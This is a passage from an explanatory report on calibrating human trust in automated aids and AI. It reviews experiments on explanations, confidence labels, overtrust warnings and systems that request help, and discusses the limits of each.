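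The outcome had a larger effect. By the end, participants whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission failed. The explanation did not significantly change this difference, although Kox and colleagues had expected it to reduce the loss of trust after a failure. Outcome bias may account for some of the loss of trust, but the quicksand was also real evidence that the robot had misjudged the riverbed.

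The explanation did little to help participants accept good decisions and reject bad ones, because they heard the same words before a successful detour as before a disastrous one. It did not mention how certain the robot was that the riverbed was passable, which would have let participants judge whether the risk was sensible before they saw the outcome. Participants had to follow the robot, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation would have affected their reliance.

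### Showing how confident a system is

Confidence displays show how likely the automation is to be right. A driver could follow a forecast marked 95 per cent and check the webcam when the figure is 60. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the vehicle experiment. For 67 of the 131 students, the aid labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right, which matched the aid's actual accuracy.

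Students who saw the confidence labels were no more accurate overall than those who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in speed, workload or trust. But students who saw the labels relied on the aid less when it was only somewhat confident. They rejected more of its wrong advice (74 per cent, compared with 64 when it was highly confident) but also accepted less of its right advice (87 per cent, compared with 91). They also took between half a second and a second longer and reported more work. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, as measured by *d′*, did not differ significantly between the two labels.

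The labels also had little room to improve decisions. A person who knew nothing about the vehicles should accept advice whether it is 60 or 90 per cent likely to be right, so the label would never change the decision. The students did know something about the vehicles, but with their *d′* of 1.8, someone who used the labels perfectly would be right in about 87 per cent of missions, compared with 85 per cent for someone who knew only that the aid was right three times in four. A gain of two percentage points is easy to miss in an experiment of this size. The transparent display, by contrast, showed students where a particular recommendation had gone wrong.

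This may explain why some earlier studies had better results. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), an aid that advised pilots on dealing with ice was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high but only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw its confidence were less likely to accept wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which avoided many errors but meant losing the 25 per cent that was right. Graded alarms have also helped people who were doing a second task, perhaps because they had less time to check each alarm. But Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence as a rating, a ratio or a percentage when people judged coloured dots.

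*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the vehicle experiment, 60 per cent of right recommendations and 20 per cent of wrong ones were labelled "highly confident", so confidence levels overlapped considerably between the two groups. In *Learning to Trust*, the overlap was so small that an ideal observer who saw only the AI's confidence could have told its right answers from its wrong ones 97 per cent of the time. The 200 participants had no other useful information, because the dots that they and the AI were supposedly counting were equal in number.

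| How the AI reported confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher confidence when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. The reversed scale was much harder to correct for, and 44 per cent of those who saw it never learned to use it well. All participants saw the result after every trial, so the experiment does not show whether people could make these corrections without outcome feedback.

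Better calibration may not lead to better decisions, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which showing people an AI's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it.

### Warnings about misplaced trust

Users may ignore information that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested warnings that appear only when a person seems to trust a system too much. Participants did the pothole task described earlier, inspecting roads by hand or leaving the job to a drone. The screen always showed the drone's reliability. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in a storm.

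To detect overtrust, the software needs estimates of how often the drone is right and how often the person would be right without it. When the person chooses the drone, the software assumes they consider it more reliable than themselves. It counts that choice as a sign of overtrust if the estimates show that the person would be right more often. A warning appears only if the person also made at least one such choice in the previous two inspections.

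Okamura and Yamada tested four warnings and analysed the results of 116 people. They excluded another 78, most of whom had flown the drone off course and run out of time.

| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
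| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Only the written warning led to significantly more manual inspection in the storm than no warning. It also significantly improved people's ability to tell damaged roads from sound ones, but the differences in the share of correct inspections could be due to chance.

More frequent manual inspection is enough to explain the better results. In the storm, people who inspected by hand were right about 86 per cent of the time, and the drone was right half the time. Someone who does 22 per cent of inspections by hand and uses the drone for the rest should be correct on 58 per cent, and someone who does 63 per cent by hand should be correct on 73 per cent. The actual figures were close, at 60 and 72 per cent. Participants may therefore have simply obeyed the warning, without learning which of the drone's reports to doubt. The researchers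 had expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10, so the extra checking would add about two seconds per inspection on average.

In their other experiment that year, with 70 people, Okamura and Yamada also warned those who seemed to trust the drone too little. Among people who started in a storm, manual inspection with warnings fell significantly when the weather cleared, from 45 to 22 per cent. Without warnings it fell from 46 to 32 per cent, which could be chance. But when the storm returned, people who had received no warnings also adjusted, and inspected 63 per cent by hand. They seem to have learned from experience some of what they would have learned sooner with warnings.

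*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, the University of Western Australia experiment mentioned above, tested a less specific warning. People whose trust seemed inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. This did not make their use of the aid more accurate or add to the benefit of transparency. Okamura and Yamada's warning, by contrast, pointed to a different choice that was much more likely to be right. Advice to be careful helps only people who were careless before and who can find the error once they look.

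### When the warning rests on a wrong estimate

Okamura and Yamada controlled the drone's reliability in their experiments, so they knew when its reliability had dropped. A real system would have to estimate its own reliability, perhaps from its sensors. Suppose a navigation program follows the same rule, warns about both too much and too little trust, and uses the correct figure of 75 per cent for how often the driver is right.

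| Program's true reliability | Its estimate | Driver's usual choice | Warning | Driver's accuracy if they obey any warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Follow the program | Too much trust | Rises from 50% to 75% |
| 50% | 90% | Follow the program | None | Stays at 50% |
| 50% | 90% | Judge alone | Too little trust | Falls from 75% to 50% |
| 90% | 50% | Follow the program | Too much trust | Falls from 90% to 75% |

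In the third row, a driver who has rightly stopped following a faulty program receives a warning to follow it again. This is most likely when the program has not detected the fault, for example when a sensor is stuck at its last normal reading.

An estimate of the person's accuracy can also be wrong. Suppose the program is right 70 per cent of the time in light snow and its maker assumes that every driver is right 75 per cent of the time. The program will then warn a new driver who is right only 60 per cent of the time not to rely on it, and obeying would lower that driver's accuracy by ten percentage points. The software can also misinterpret the choice of a user who picks the drone only to save time. Okamura and Yamada suggest comparing the expected value of each choice instead of its accuracy, but that would require knowing how much the person values their time.

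The test system in *CRiDiT* (2026) uses a different rule. It subtracts an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, and gives a warning when the difference exceeds a threshold in either direction. It also prompts the language model to respond differently. If both estimates are on a scale from 0 to 100 and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

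| Threshold | Warnings to a user whose trust is exactly right | Warnings to a user who trusts 30 points too much |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 29% of checks | 86% of checks |
| 30 points | 3% of checks | 50% of checks |

The paper recommends a lower threshold where the risks are higher. A lower threshold catches more overtrust, but frequent false warnings could lead people to ignore real ones, as with the rockfall alarm described earlier. The rule also doesn't account for the user's own ability, so it could warn a driver who overrates the program but is still right to follow it.

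*Adjust for Trust* proposes intervening only when users report very high or very low trust, because people tended to rely on the AI inappropriately at those levels. Asking users about their trust avoids inferring it from their choices. But a threshold based on trust alone would also flag a person whose very high trust in an excellent system is justified.

### Systems that ask for help

A system can assess its own competence on each case, rather than the user's trust, and request help when it is likely to fail. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared two ways of doing this. Participants worked with software that sorted pictures into ten classes, such as cat or ship, and was right 80 per cent of the time. For each picture, the screen showed whether the software was requesting help, and the participant had five seconds to decide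 whether to supply the label.

One version took its confidence from the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network, which the researchers had trained to output 1 for right labels and 0 for wrong ones. Eight people worked with both versions, on 50 pictures each.

| Average per 50 pictures | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
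|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that the participant let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Right labels that the participant needlessly replaced | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Final labels correct | 90% | 95% |

The software labelled 40 pictures correctly and ten wrongly. The share of correct labels that participants accepted rose from about 77 to 90 per cent, and the share of wrong labels they rejected rose from about 53 to 76 per cent. Neither the transparent display nor the confidence labels in the vehicle experiment improved both rates. Participants also stepped in less often, about 12 times instead of 15. Reported trust was about 34 per cent higher, although the software's own labelling was no more accurate. That increase is reasonable if participants were rating the software as a partner that asked for help when needed, but not if they concluded that its labels were more accurate.

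The task made success easier because the pictures were clear enough for people to label almost perfectly, so their help was nearly always worth having. A van driver who is unsure about the pass cannot give a program such reliable help. All the participants were engineers and scientists at the laboratory that built the system. A second round with eight more people had similar results, and trust was about 52 per cent higher for the trained version.

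The way the system adapted to its users could also make overreliance harder to correct. In the first round, the software asked for help whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50 per cent. The threshold fell by five points each time a participant ignored a request and rose by five each time a participant stepped in unasked. If a tired user ignored three requests, the threshold would fall to 35 per cent, and the software would stop asking about pictures on which its confidence was 40 per cent. The user would then get fewer of the requests that might have corrected the overreliance.

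Warmsley and colleagues also point out that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in situations new to the system. A program that has never encountered freezing fog might report high confidence in a wrong judgment about the pass. Drivers who had learned that it requests help when its confidence is low would take the absence of a request as a reason not to check.
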